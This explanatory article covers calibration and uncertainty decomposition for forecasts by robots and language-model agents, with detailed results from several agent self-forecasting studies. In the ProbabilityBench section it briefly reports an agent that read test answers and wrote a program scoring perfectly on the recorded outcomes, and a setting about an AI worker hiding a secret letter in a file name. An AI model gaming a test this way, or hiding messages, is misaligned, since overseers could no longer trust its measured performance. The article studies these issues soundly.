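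*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A model predicts from an X-ray that a bone has a 50% chance of needing a cast. The 50% may reflect a truly ambiguous scan, or a clear one that the model can't interpret.

The same problem arises with completion times. Suppose a robot makes one trip to each address and forecasts a normal distribution with a mean of 20 minutes and a variance of 4. The average for this address may be known to be exactly 20 minutes, with traffic adding a variance of 4. Or traffic may add a variance of only 1, and uncertainty about the address's average may add the other 3. The variances of independent normal quantities add, so both cases give the same forecast distribution.

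The PIT, the coverage and the CRPS use only that distribution and the actual time, so they are the same for both splits. If the robot also reports the split, reporting the wrong one does not worsen its results on these checks.

### What single runs can still show

Ordinary calibration does put an upper limit on the random part. Let θ be a task's true chance of success. Among tasks with a calibrated forecast q, the average of θ is q, and

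E[θ(1 − θ)] = q(1 − q) − Var(θ)

The variance of θ can't be negative, so the average random part is at most q(1 − q). For forecasts of 50%, this limit is 0.25, which adds no information because θ(1 − θ) never exceeds 0.25. For calibrated forecasts of 99%, the limit is 0.0099, so neither the random part nor the variance of θ can be large.

More information about the tasks can lower the limit. For the earlier 100 deliveries with a 70% forecast, separating short trips from long ones lowers it from 0.21 to about 0.142. Traffic data might lower it further.

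Single runs can't establish a lower limit above zero for the random part, because any set of results is consistent with every task having had a fixed outcome. Ruling that out takes an assumption, such as that similar tasks have similar chances of success. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that, without assumptions about the process, single outcomes generally can't show how close a machine-learning model's probabilities are to the true ones.

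### What a second run adds

Running each task twice, independently, makes it possible to estimate the random part. If a task's true chance of success is θ, the probability of a success followed by a failure is θ(1 − θ), and the reverse order is equally likely, so the two runs disagree with probability 2θ(1 − θ). Half the disagreement rate therefore estimates the average of θ(1 − θ), which is the random part. Half of the pairs disagree if every task is a coin flip, and none do if each task always succeeds or always fails.

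Suppose the agent states 50% for 100 tasks and the tester runs each task twice.

| Result of the two runs | Observed tasks | Expected if every task is a coin flip | Expected if every outcome is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 35 | 25 | 50 |
| One of each | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| Both fail | 35 | 25 | 50 |

Half of the 200 runs succeed, so the total variance is 0.25. The random part is half the 30% disagreement rate, or 0.15. The other 0.10 comes from differences between tasks. Its square root is 0.32, so the tasks' true chances typically lie about 32 percentage points from the 50% forecast. With 100 tasks, the 95% interval for the disagreement rate runs from 21% to 39%, and the interval for the random part runs from about 0.105 to 0.195.

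The between-task part can also be computed directly by multiplying the errors of two runs of the same task, which estimates the squared distance between the forecast and that task's own chance of success. With a forecast of 50%, the product is 0.25 when the runs agree and −0.25 when they disagree, so 70 agreements and 30 disagreements give an average of (70 × 0.25 − 30 × 0.25) / 100 = 0.10. Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE also multiplies errors, but from two different tasks with neighbouring forecasts, and its expected value here would be zero because the forecasts are calibrated.

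An operator can use the same table to estimate how much a retry would help. About half of the 30 disagreements should be a failure followed by a success, so about 15 of the 50 tasks that fail at first (30%) would succeed on a second attempt. The agent's forecast suggests that 50% would.

The 0.15 depends on the tasks and the test conditions, while the 0.10 also depends on the forecaster. Suppose half of the tasks have an 82% chance of success and half have an 18% chance. A forecaster who could tell the two groups apart would give those numbers as its forecasts. Repeated runs would still disagree on about 30% of the tasks, but the true chances would no longer vary among tasks with the same forecast. The tester should therefore do the calculation separately for each forecast value.

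The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance that lies between tasks, here 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4. Mustahsan and colleagues' values of 0.30 to 0.77 on the GAIA questions imply that randomness between runs made up 23% to 70% of the variance in their agents' results.

Pairs of trips also work for completion times. Half the average squared difference between the times of two trips to the same address estimates the random variance, which would be about 4 for the first robot and about 1 for the second.

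### Forecasting the pair

A forecaster can state how much of its uncertainty comes from ignorance, and pairs of runs on the same task make that statement testable. The forecaster gives each task a probability p and a variance V. Johnson and colleagues call the forecasts second-order calibrated if, among tasks the forecaster treats alike, the true chances of success have mean p and variance V.

Nobody observes the true chances, but Johnson and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to ordinary calibration for pairs of outcomes. For success and failure, the two numbers translate into

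P(both succeed) = p² + V

P(one of each) = 2[p(1 − p) − V]

P(both fail) = (1 − p)² + V

With p at 50% and V at 0.10, these are 35%, 30% and 35%, which match the results from the 100 tasks exactly. If the agent had instead claimed that every task was a coin flip, V would be zero and the expected counts would be 25, 50 and 25. The chi-squared statistic would be 100/25 + 400/50 + 100/25 = 16, far above the 5% limit of 6.0. If the agent had claimed that every outcome was fixed, a single disagreement between two runs of the same task would refute the claim.

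Johnson and colleagues train models to forecast pairs by letting them see one answer before they predict the other. The paper's title refers to this step because an expert gains nothing from seeing someone else's answer. In the example, learning that the first run succeeded should raise the forecast for the second from 50% to 70%. Multiplying the 50% by the 20-point rise recovers the variance of 0.10.

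The variance also limits how far off the forecasts can be for individual tasks. At most a share β of the tasks can have a true chance of success more than √(V/β) from the forecast. If V is 0.10 and β is 5%, that distance is 1.41, which is useless because no forecast can be off by more than 1. Guaranteeing that 95% of the tasks lie within ten percentage points of the forecast would require a V of 0.0005 or less. Another version of the guarantee also covers miscalibrated forecasters if the tester has a separate set of paired outcomes, but Johnson and colleagues' example uses a million pairs.

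They tested the training method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs that at least 50 people each labelled. The share of people who chose a label served as its true probability. The table compares the variance that two methods stated with their actual squared error. (The figures are sums over the ten possible labels, and the harder task adds labels and scrambles the middle of each picture.)

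| Method | Stated variance | Actual squared error | Stated, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Best network trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, used the disagreement among its members to estimate its uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Its error nearly tripled on the harder task, but the variance it reported didn't change, because the networks were wrong in similar ways and so still agreed.

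In a second experiment, closer to robotics, a model learned to cross a grid with a frozen lake by imitating experts, who always knew which patch of ice was unsafe. The model could see the patch in only half of the episodes. When the patch was hidden, the model gave a path over the lake a much higher probability after seeing that another expert had taken it, a sign that the model lacked information the experts had. The software rejected paths with a large increase of this kind and chose safe ones around the lake.

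### Longer snapshots

A k-snapshot is the set of outcomes from k independent runs of one task, so a pair is a 2-snapshot. Two runs are enough to estimate the average of θ(1 − θ), but very different sets of tasks can produce the same pairs. Compare these two:

- Half of the tasks have an 82% chance of success and half have an 18% chance.
- A fifth of the tasks always succeed, a fifth always fail, and the rest are coin flips.

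Both sets give pairs in the proportions 35%, 30% and 35%. With ten runs per task, about 14% of the tasks in the first set would have the same outcome in all ten, compared with 40% in the second. An operator deciding whether to keep retrying needs to know which set they have, because retrying won't help with a task that always fails.

Ahdritz and colleagues extend the definition to cover this. Their forecaster states a distribution of possible success probabilities, such as "half at 82% and half at 18%". The forecasts are higher-order calibrated if the true chances, among tasks given the same forecast, have that distribution. Nobody can check this directly, so they define a version for each k, in which the forecaster predicts how often each number of successes from 0 to k will occur in k runs of a task. With k = 1 this is ordinary calibration, with k = 2 it is Johnson and colleagues' condition,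 and as k grows it approaches higher-order calibration.

Calibration for k-snapshots provably limits the error in the full distribution. For success and failure, the extra error is at most 1/(2√k) on the probability scale, which is 35 percentage points for k = 2, 16 for k = 10 and 5 for k = 100. Two runs per task are enough if the tester measures the random part by θ(1 − θ). Shannon entropy needs more runs, because sets of tasks with the same average θ(1 − θ) can have different average entropies. The two sets above both have an average θ(1 − θ) of 0.15, but their average entropies are 0.68 and 0.60 bits. In an experiment on CIFAR-10H that used entropy, the estimates of the random part kept improving well beyond k = 2.

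By Ahdritz and colleagues' formula, running about 1,000 tasks twice each is enough to learn the distribution of 2-snapshots for one forecast value to within five points on average, with 95% confidence. For ten runs each, the formula gives about 2,100 tasks, or 21,000 runs. Ahdritz and colleagues leave open whether it is better to use a fixed number of runs on more tasks or on more repeats of each task.

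A central theorem on higher-order calibration says that a higher-order calibrated forecaster states the right amount of randomness on average over the tasks that get the same forecast, but not necessarily for each task. Suppose half of the tasks with a 50% forecast are coin flips and the other half have fixed outcomes. Measured as variance, the random part is 0.25 for each coin flip and zero for each fixed task, so the average is 0.125. A forecaster that can't tell the two kinds apart would state 0.125 for every task and still be higher-order calibrated. Finding the random part for one particular task requires running it many times. If the task has a 50% chance of success, estimating that chance to within ten points takes about 100 runs.

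Some forecasters express ignorance as a set of probabilities, such as everything between 30% and 70%, instead of a distribution. In *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations*, Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025) note that one outcome per input is too few to check directly whether such a set contains the truth. They instead test whether some weighted average of the set's members is calibrated, with weights that may change from input to input. Failing the test shows that the set misses the truth, but passing doesn't show that the set contains it. A set containing only 50% would pass in the world where every task's true chance is 0% or 100%.

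### What counts as a repeat

Repeated runs must be independent draws from the same conditions. For a software agent, the tester has to restore the files, databases and accounts to their original state, clear the agent's memory and turn off any cache of earlier answers. A robot must start from the same position with a recharged battery, and the parcel must be back in its original place. Simulators make this easy, but they include only the randomness their designers put in.

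Each run also needs fresh randomness. If a simulator starts from the same random seed every time, the runs always agree and every task appears to have a fixed outcome. Two runs at the same moment can also agree too often, because they may share a server outage or a traffic jam. The sampling temperature should stay at the value used in operation.

If memory leaks from the first run to the second, the second should succeed more often. A tester can check for this by looking at the pairs of runs that disagree. Without a leak, a failure followed by a success should be about as common as a success followed by a failure. If 22 of the 30 disagreements in the example had been failures followed by successes, the imbalance would have a two-sided p-value of about 1.6%.

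Grading errors can look like randomness. Suppose every task has a fixed outcome but the grader marks 5% of runs wrongly, independently each time. About 9.5% of pairs of runs would then disagree, and the tester would report a random part of nearly 0.05 instead of zero. A broken test that always rejects a correct solution, by contrast, makes the runs agree, so the task looks like one the agent can't do.

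The tester must also choose what to keep fixed between runs, because that choice changes the measured random part. Among the 100 deliveries with a 70% forecast, the true chance of success is 90% on dry days and 50% on wet days, and the two are equally common. If the weather can change between the two runs of a delivery, the runs disagree 42% of the time and the random part is 0.21. If both runs have the same weather, they disagree 34% of the time and the random part is 0.17. The remaining 0.04 comes from not knowing the weather.

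Both results are correct. The first suits a robot that must forecast a week ahead, and the second suits one that could check the sky before it leaves. A report should therefore list what the tester held fixed, because readers can't interpret "aleatoric uncertainty: 0.21" without it. Some conditions can't be repeated at all. Ahdritz and colleagues give health outcomes as an example, because each patient has only one.

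### A robot arm and a drone

In *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023) tried to separate the two parts without repeated runs. They used two simulators. In one, a jointed arm pushed a ball to a target while random noise disturbed the arm's motors. In the other, a drone carried a payload to a target, and the payload's mass varied from flight to flight and was hidden from the model.

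Their method has three steps:

1. Train an ensemble of networks to predict the whole trajectory, and treat the spread of their predictions as epistemic uncertainty.
2. Pick one network at random for each training trajectory, and subtract its prediction from what actually happened. They call the difference the aleatoric residual.
3. Train a second, generative model to produce such residuals, and add them to an ensemble member's prediction to get a forecast.

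They then forecast whether the arm or drone would reach its target in time, in 250 scenarios per simulator. They repeated the test with models trained on much less data (a tenth as much for the arm). The comparison models were a generative model trained on the full trajectories and a simpler network that predicts a normal distribution one step ahead.

| Brier score | Residual model | Full generative model | One-step normal model |
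|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, more data | 0.072 | 0.391 | 0.416 |
| Arm, less data | 0.061 | 0.439 | 0.539 |
| Drone, more data | 0.190 | 0.272 | 0.712 |
| Drone, less data | 0.245 | 0.327 | 0.782 |

The residual model scored best in every row. Its forecasts for the arm were good, but for the drone with less data they barely beat a constant forecast of 50%, which always scores 0.25. Both comparison models did worse than that constant in every row, so beating them is only weak evidence of good forecasting.

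Acharya and colleagues describe their estimates as calibrated and their method as isolating aleatoric uncertainty. The Brier score alone supports neither claim. It mixes calibration with discrimination, and it depends only on the total forecast, so a model that wrongly divides its uncertainty between randomness and its own error could get the same score. Their other measure compares the distribution of forecast trajectories with that of observed ones. They argue that a match shows the random part is right, because the variation in observed trajectories comes entirely from aleatoric sources. But a model can also match that distribution when part of the spread in its forecasts comes from its own error.

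The residual itself contains such error. Suppose trips average 20 minutes with a random variance of 1, and two networks predict 19 and 21 minutes. The average squared difference between the actual time and a randomly chosen network's prediction is 2, of which 1 comes from randomness and 1 from the network's mistake. That is twice the variance around the ensemble's average prediction, so the "aleatoric" part is larger than the total. Training the generative model on the final forecast, as Acharya and colleagues do, brings the total closer to the observed trajectories but doesn't correct the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They acknowledge that the generative model may add its own epistemic uncertainty, but expect the effect to be smaller.

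The drone's payload counts as random only because the model isn't given its mass. The mass stays the same during a flight, and a scale under the landing pad would make it an ordinary input. If a tester flies each scenario twice, the payload's effect appears as variation between pairs when both flights carry the same payload, and within pairs when each flight gets a new one. Since both environments are simulators, a tester could rerun each of the 250 scenarios many times and compare the random part of the forecast with the actual variation across runs.

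### Tasks with known probabilities

Testers can also invent tasks whose true probabilities they can calculate. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has three text settings, in which the forecaster reads a memo and estimates the probability that a paper will be accepted, that a company will default, or that an AI worker has hidden a secret letter in a file name. In each setting, software draws a set of underlying factors from a known distribution, and a fixed rule turns them into an outcome. The memo reveals only some of the factors. The true probability of an outcome given the memo is the total probability of all factor combinations that fit the memo and lead to that outcome, divided by the total probability of all combinations that fit the memo.

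The file-name setting shows how the calculation works. The worker hides the letter half of the time, always at the same position for a given type of report, and otherwise fills that position at random from the 26 letters of the alphabet. Suppose the memo narrows the secret letter down to m possibilities, and the letter at that position is one of them. This is certain if the worker hid the letter and has a chance of m/26 if not, so the probability that the worker hid it is

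1 / (1 + m/26) = 26 / (26 + m)

If the memo gives the exact letter, m is 1 and the probability is 96%. If it gives a range of eight letters, the probability is 76%. The file is the same in both cases, so the probabilities differ only because the forecaster knows less in the second.

The default setting separates two sources of this uncertainty. When the memo shows all eight of the company's main factors, the best possible forecaster still errs in 2.6% of cases, because the rule includes a small adjustment that is never in the memo. Hiding two factors raises the error rate to 16.7%. With those factors hidden but no adjustment, it would be 15.8%, so nearly all of the "irreducible" error in the harder version comes from deliberately withheld information.

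Dai and colleagues used the known probabilities to test the measurement methods. One method estimates multicalibration error, the largest calibration gap among a list of groups after weighting each gap by group size. The true probabilities have no such error, but the estimate for them was above zero at every sample size, for the same reason that a perfect forecaster gets a positive ECE. Two standard methods that use similar past cases to estimate the lowest possible error rate often gave ranges entirely above the true value, even with 4,000 cases. An engineer who trusted these ranges would think a forecaster had less room to improve than it did.

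They also tested snapshots in the default setting with two factors hidden. They recorded two outcomes for each of 2,000 cases and used the share of positive outcomes to predict the distribution of 2-snapshots. This prediction was off by 0.017, but it was off by 0.144 as an estimate of the distribution of true probabilities. The gap narrowed as the number of outcomes per case rose towards 50.

Two runs are still enough to estimate the average of θ(1 − θ), as Ahdritz and colleagues showed, but not if the tester treats the observed shares as the true chances. In the example with 100 tasks, the observed shares are 0%, 50% and 100%, and the average of share × (1 − share) is 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075, half the correct value of 0.15. With k runs per task, multiplying this average by k/(k − 1) removes the bias.

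When the true probabilities are known, we can also calculate how much of a forecaster's penalty was avoidable. Dai and colleagues did this by taking each model's expected logarithmic penalty and subtracting the penalty that the true probabilities would get. In the paper-acceptance setting, the difference rose from 0.199 to 0.411 for the language model GPT-5.6 Luna as the number of solved examples in its prompt went from 0 to 50. For Jev, a model built to output probabilities, it fell from 0.248 to 0.203.

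In another test, an agent that could read the test answers wrote a program that got 100% of the recorded outcomes right in one version of the default setting. Its expected accuracy under the true probabilities was 96.1%, below the 97.5% that the best honest forecaster could reach. On real data nobody knows this maximum, so a perfect result is harder to recognise as cheating.

The settings gain this precision by being less realistic. The memos come from fixed templates, and the designers invented the factors and their probabilities. The settings are good for checking a measurement method before a tester applies it to real tasks, but a forecaster's results on them may not carry over to deliveries or code.

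### The dispute over separating the two parts

Many machine-learning methods give separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty after training on only one outcome per case. The usual method uses an ensemble and treats the average uncertainty within its members' forecasts as aleatoric and the disagreement between them as epistemic. If two members' forecasts are 30% and 70%, the average variance within the forecasts is 0.21 and the variance between them is 0.04. If both forecasts are 50% but every outcome is fixed in advance, the method gives an epistemic part of zero when the correct value is 0.25.

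*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 19 methods on photographs. Twelve of them produce a distribution of forecasts that formulas of this kind can split into two parts. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the rank correlation between the two parts was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods. On a smaller collection, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. The two parts therefore carried nearly the same information.

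Some correlation is natural, because ambiguous photographs are also rare in the training data, so the networks have learned less about them. But Mucsányi and colleagues put this correlation at no more than 0.45. They also found two separate estimators with a correlation of only 0.15. One was an ordinary network's uncertainty, and the other measured how far a photograph lay from the training data. The pair is promising, but the second estimator had been trained on the same kind of distorted pictures as the test used, and it lost its lead when the distortions became stronger.

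de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object that correlation proves nothing by itself. If the true uncertainties rise and fall together, good estimates of them must do so too. They changed one at a time instead. Shrinking the training set should raise only the epistemic estimate, and randomly swapping labels should raise only the aleatoric one.

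For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty (from limited knowledge) tracked the size of the training set, and the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty (from randomness in the data) tracked label swapping, both almost perfectly. The epistemic estimate passed this test because it hardly changed with label swapping, with a correlation of 0.015. The aleatoric estimate also changed strongly with the size of the training set, with a correlation of 0.947 in absolute value, so it failed. On the smaller collection of photographs, an ensemble pretrained on ImageNet did worse overall than one trained from scratch. Its four correlations were off from their ideal values by 0.545 on average, compared with 0.332 for the ensemble trained from scratch. Results for pretrained networks, which Mucsányi and colleagues used on ImageNet, may therefore not carry over to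 networks trained from scratch.

This evidence is also limited because de Jong and colleagues look at averages over whole data sets, so an estimate could pass their test and still be wrong for most individual photographs. Another limit is that forecasters learn less from noisier outcomes. After 100 runs of a task, the standard error of the observed success rate is 5 percentage points if the true rate is 50% and 1.4 points if it is 98%. A good epistemic estimate should therefore rise somewhat with noise, but the test would count that rise as a fault because it treats ignorance as nearly constant when labels become noisier.

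Other researchers doubt that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" name two definite quantities. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner that has narrowed a success probability down to two options, 0% and 100%. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining options, but close to its minimum if it means the number of options left. Both definitions have serious defenders. A similar ambiguity arises when someone fits a straight line to curved data. The error that remains after unlimited data is irreducible if they consider only straight lines, but reducible if they are willing to try a curve.

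*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* makes a related criticism of the ensemble formulas. People usually want to know how much the forecast's uncertainty would shrink with unlimited new data. Disagreement within an ensemble only estimates this, and the estimate can be far off. The disagreement can still be useful for choosing which data to collect next, because that choice depends on what the model would learn from the next few observations.

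These objections are weaker for repeated runs. Once the tester has fixed the event, the system and the conditions, the average of θ(1 − θ) is a definite number, and the tester can estimate it from pairs of runs without assuming anything about how the forecaster works. It is still unclear whether methods trained on single outcomes can produce the same number. On present evidence, an operator should treat their aleatoric figures as unchecked until someone has compared them with reruns.

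But repeated runs can't show which uncertainty is reducible, because that depends on what the system is allowed to do. Kirchhof and colleagues stress this point for language-model agents, which can ask questions and look things up. Suppose a user asks an agent to book "the morning flight", but there are two, and the agent picks one at random. It would succeed in about half of repeated runs, and the tester would attribute the result entirely to chance. If the agent could ask which flight the user meant, it would succeed every time.

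## What calibration tests have found in language-model agents

Two studies, from December 2025 and February 2026, tested in detail how well language-model agents predict their own success at programming. In both, the agents predicted far more successes than they achieved. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the numbers don't describe current models.

### Before, during and after a coding task

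Kaddour and colleagues (February 2026) drew 100 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, whose fixes change 107 lines in about four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted all 100. A separate agent running on the same model then forecast the result at several stages. These are the average forecasts:

| Stage | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
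| Before execution | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Finished patch, after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

A hundred tasks are enough to detect errors this large. If GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts for finished patches had been calibrated, the number of successes would have averaged 73, with a standard deviation of at most 4.4. It actually succeeded 35 times, more than eight standard deviations below that average. The shortfall is 13 standard deviations for Gemini and 7 for Claude.

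Grading errors are a bigger concern than chance, because OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. If the tests had rejected a correct patch on every broken task, Claude's true success rate would be 57%, close to its average forecast of 61%. Gemini's would be 52%, still 25 points below its forecast. The tests probably didn't reject a correct patch on every broken task, but the evidence of overconfidence is clearly weaker for Claude than for Gemini.

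The Brier scores were also poor. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.23 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The best scores from any prompt, before or after execution, were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

The forecasts separated successes from failures only slightly better than chance, if at all. The table gives the AUROC, with the 95% intervals that Kaddour and colleagues report.

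| Stage | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before execution | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| A quarter of the way through | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Halfway | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Three quarters | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Finished patch | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| Finished patch, after looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

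For all three models, forecasts made before execution had a higher AUROC than forecasts for finished patches, although the forecaster had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the forecaster from how hard the task is. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a browser. Before execution, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, which was not knowing the exact name of an internal option. After seeing a tidy patch, it raised the forecast to 82%, but the patch failed.

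That explanation is reasonable, but the effect is unproven. The intervals overlap heavily, and the differences are only 2 to 9 points. If the stage made no difference, early forecasts would still do better for all three models about one time in eight, or more often because the models share tasks. Narrowing each interval to four points either way would take about 1,000 tasks, though a paired comparison might need fewer. The preprint says that early forecasts tend to discriminate better and that the differences are not always significant. The abstract in Kaddour and colleagues' conference listing omits this caution and states the effect as a fact.

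During execution, confidence fell on 71% of the tasks for GPT-5.2-Codex and 97% for Claude, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". The average forecasts for successful and failed runs stayed within five points of each other, so the falls did little to identify runs that would fail. Claude's forecasts fell further on successful runs than on failed ones (46 points against 38). Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but with only 22 successes that could be chance.

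Claude's average forecast fell from 58% to 17%, so at some point it must have equalled the 27% success rate. At that stage, the forecasts were almost no help in telling which runs would succeed.

### Asking for bugs first

In one version of the test, the forecaster was prompted to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before judging the finished patch. This lowered the average forecast by 12 to 15 points. Expected calibration error fell for every model, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The share of failed patches given at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. The review took nearly twice as many steps and cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

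Lowering every forecast by the same amount would also have improved calibration, but not discrimination. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far forecasts fell on successful and failed patches. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts fell by 11 and 12 points respectively, so the prompt made the model more pessimistic but no better at telling the two apart. Simple recalibration afterwards would have the same effect with less computation. The falls were 5 and 18 points for Gemini and 8 and 16 for Claude, which suggests that looking for bugs did find some real faults, though neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

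The bug-hunting prompt helped with one failed patch, which added a field to a library catalogue's search request. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, having noticed that a later function would still leave the field out of the results.

Asking several models did not produce a reliable forecast. Before execution, all three models' forecasts were on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. In a small check with 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, while Gemini rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches 19 points higher than its own. The forecasts were too high in every combination, so favouritism towards a model's own work does not explain the overconfidence.

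### Forecasts with money at stake

Barkan and colleagues (December 2025) ran three experiments on older models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python tasks. Each model stated its chance of solving a task before attempting it. All the models were overconfident, even though the prompt warned that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very costly mistake.

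Most of the models could tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones better than chance. These results come from more than eleven times as many tasks as Kaddour and colleagues used, so the sampling error should be about a third as large. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to be better at telling the two kinds of task apart, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

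The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Each model received 512 sequences of nine contracts, one for each of the 2⁹ possible orders of success and failure, with $1 to win or lose on each contract. The tasks came from a group of 271 that every model had solved and a group of 193 that every model had failed. Barkan and colleagues adjusted the tasks for GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. Leaving out tasks of medium difficulty probably made the solvable and unsolvable tasks easier to tell apart than in ordinary work.

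Half of the contracts were solvable, so an agent that accepted them all would earn nothing on average, and one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract offered. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the prompt. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the time, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

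These gains came mostly from declining more often, not from getting better at telling which contracts would succeed. Suppose a model can already rank contracts a little better than chance, and 65% of the half it rates highest succeed. Accepting every contract earns nothing, while accepting only that half earns 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35), or 15 cents per contract offered. After eight contracts, every model's average forecast was still above 50%.

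Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the decisions made sense given the stated forecasts. For each level of accumulated profit w, they found the threshold p that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. Nearly all decisions fitted such a threshold. They then worked out how much the model seemed to value each level of profit, u(w), from the fact that a rational agent is indifferent at its threshold:

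p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

If the threshold at zero profit is 70%, with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(−1) is −0.7 / 0.3, or −2.33, so losing a dollar would count 2.33 times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, and they always valued a higher profit more, as a rational agent would.

Only the consistent thresholds are real evidence of rationality. The equation can be rearranged as

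u(w + 1) − u(w) = [(1 − p) / p] × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

The factor (1 − p) / p is positive for any threshold between 0% and 100%, so the valuation has to rise with profit whatever the model does. The apparent risk aversion could have other causes. Models were prompted to decline any contract they were not confident about. A model might also decline because it treats its stated 70% as something closer to 50%. The decisions were roughly consistent with the inflated forecasts, but they don't show what the models were trying to maximise.

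### Forecasts after every tool call

The third experiment used 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, counting the same model with different reasoning settings separately. The acting agent itself gave a forecast after every tool call and another after submitting its work. The prompt said that the agent would be judged on the accuracy of its forecasts and not on whether it succeeded.

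All ten models were overconfident. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident during the task, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The final forecast had a significantly higher AUROC than the first for only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others.

The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, so the AUROC improved early in the run. Their confidence then rose slowly on tasks they would fail, which narrowed the gap between the two groups and brought the AUROC below its starting value. An operator who stopped runs based on a late forecast would have done worse than one who used an earlier forecast.

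If a run ended early, Barkan and colleagues carried its last forecast forward to the later steps. Each task therefore counts once at every step, so long failed runs don't dominate the averages as they can when a tester pools all steps. But a figure for step 50 then mixes forecasts from finished runs with forecasts from runs still in progress.

### Why confidence fell in one study and rose in the other

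Both studies found large overconfidence and weak to moderate discrimination. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (June 2026) also reports that stated confidence was above the observed success rate with all three prompting methods it tested. Confidence fell during execution in Kaddour and colleagues' study but rose for the Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' study. Sampling error on 100 tasks is far too small to explain this difference, since Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence fell by 41 points between a quarter and three quarters of the way through.

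The most likely reason is who made the forecast and what they saw. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work. *Uncertainty Decomposition* suggests that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it, which would raise its confidence as the work goes on. Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent to inspect someone else's partial run, and the prompt told it to consider signs of confusion. Three quarters of the way through, that agent saw a lot of effort but no finished patch, and it may have treated "not solved yet" as "unlikely to be solved". Claude's average forecast rose from 17% at that point to 61% for the finished patch, which fits this explanation. But commitment to one's own actions can't fully explain overconfidence, because the separate reviewers of finished patches were overconfident too.

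Access to evidence could explain why final forecasts helped some models in one study but not in the other. Barkan and colleagues' agents could run code and could still see the results when they made their final forecast. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers had read-only access to the patch and the repository.

Prompt wording can also change stated confidence substantially. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) had agents search simulated market data for a way to predict returns. The prompt included a sentence stating either that success was very unlikely or that earlier research had found a real signal. The share of runs in which Claude Opus 5.5 predicted it would beat a simple benchmark rose from 32% with the first sentence to 61% with the second. For GPT-6.1 Terra, it rose from 34% to 87%. These are yes-or-no conclusions rather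 than probabilities, but prompts that mention confusion or stress serious mistakes could well shift probabilities too.

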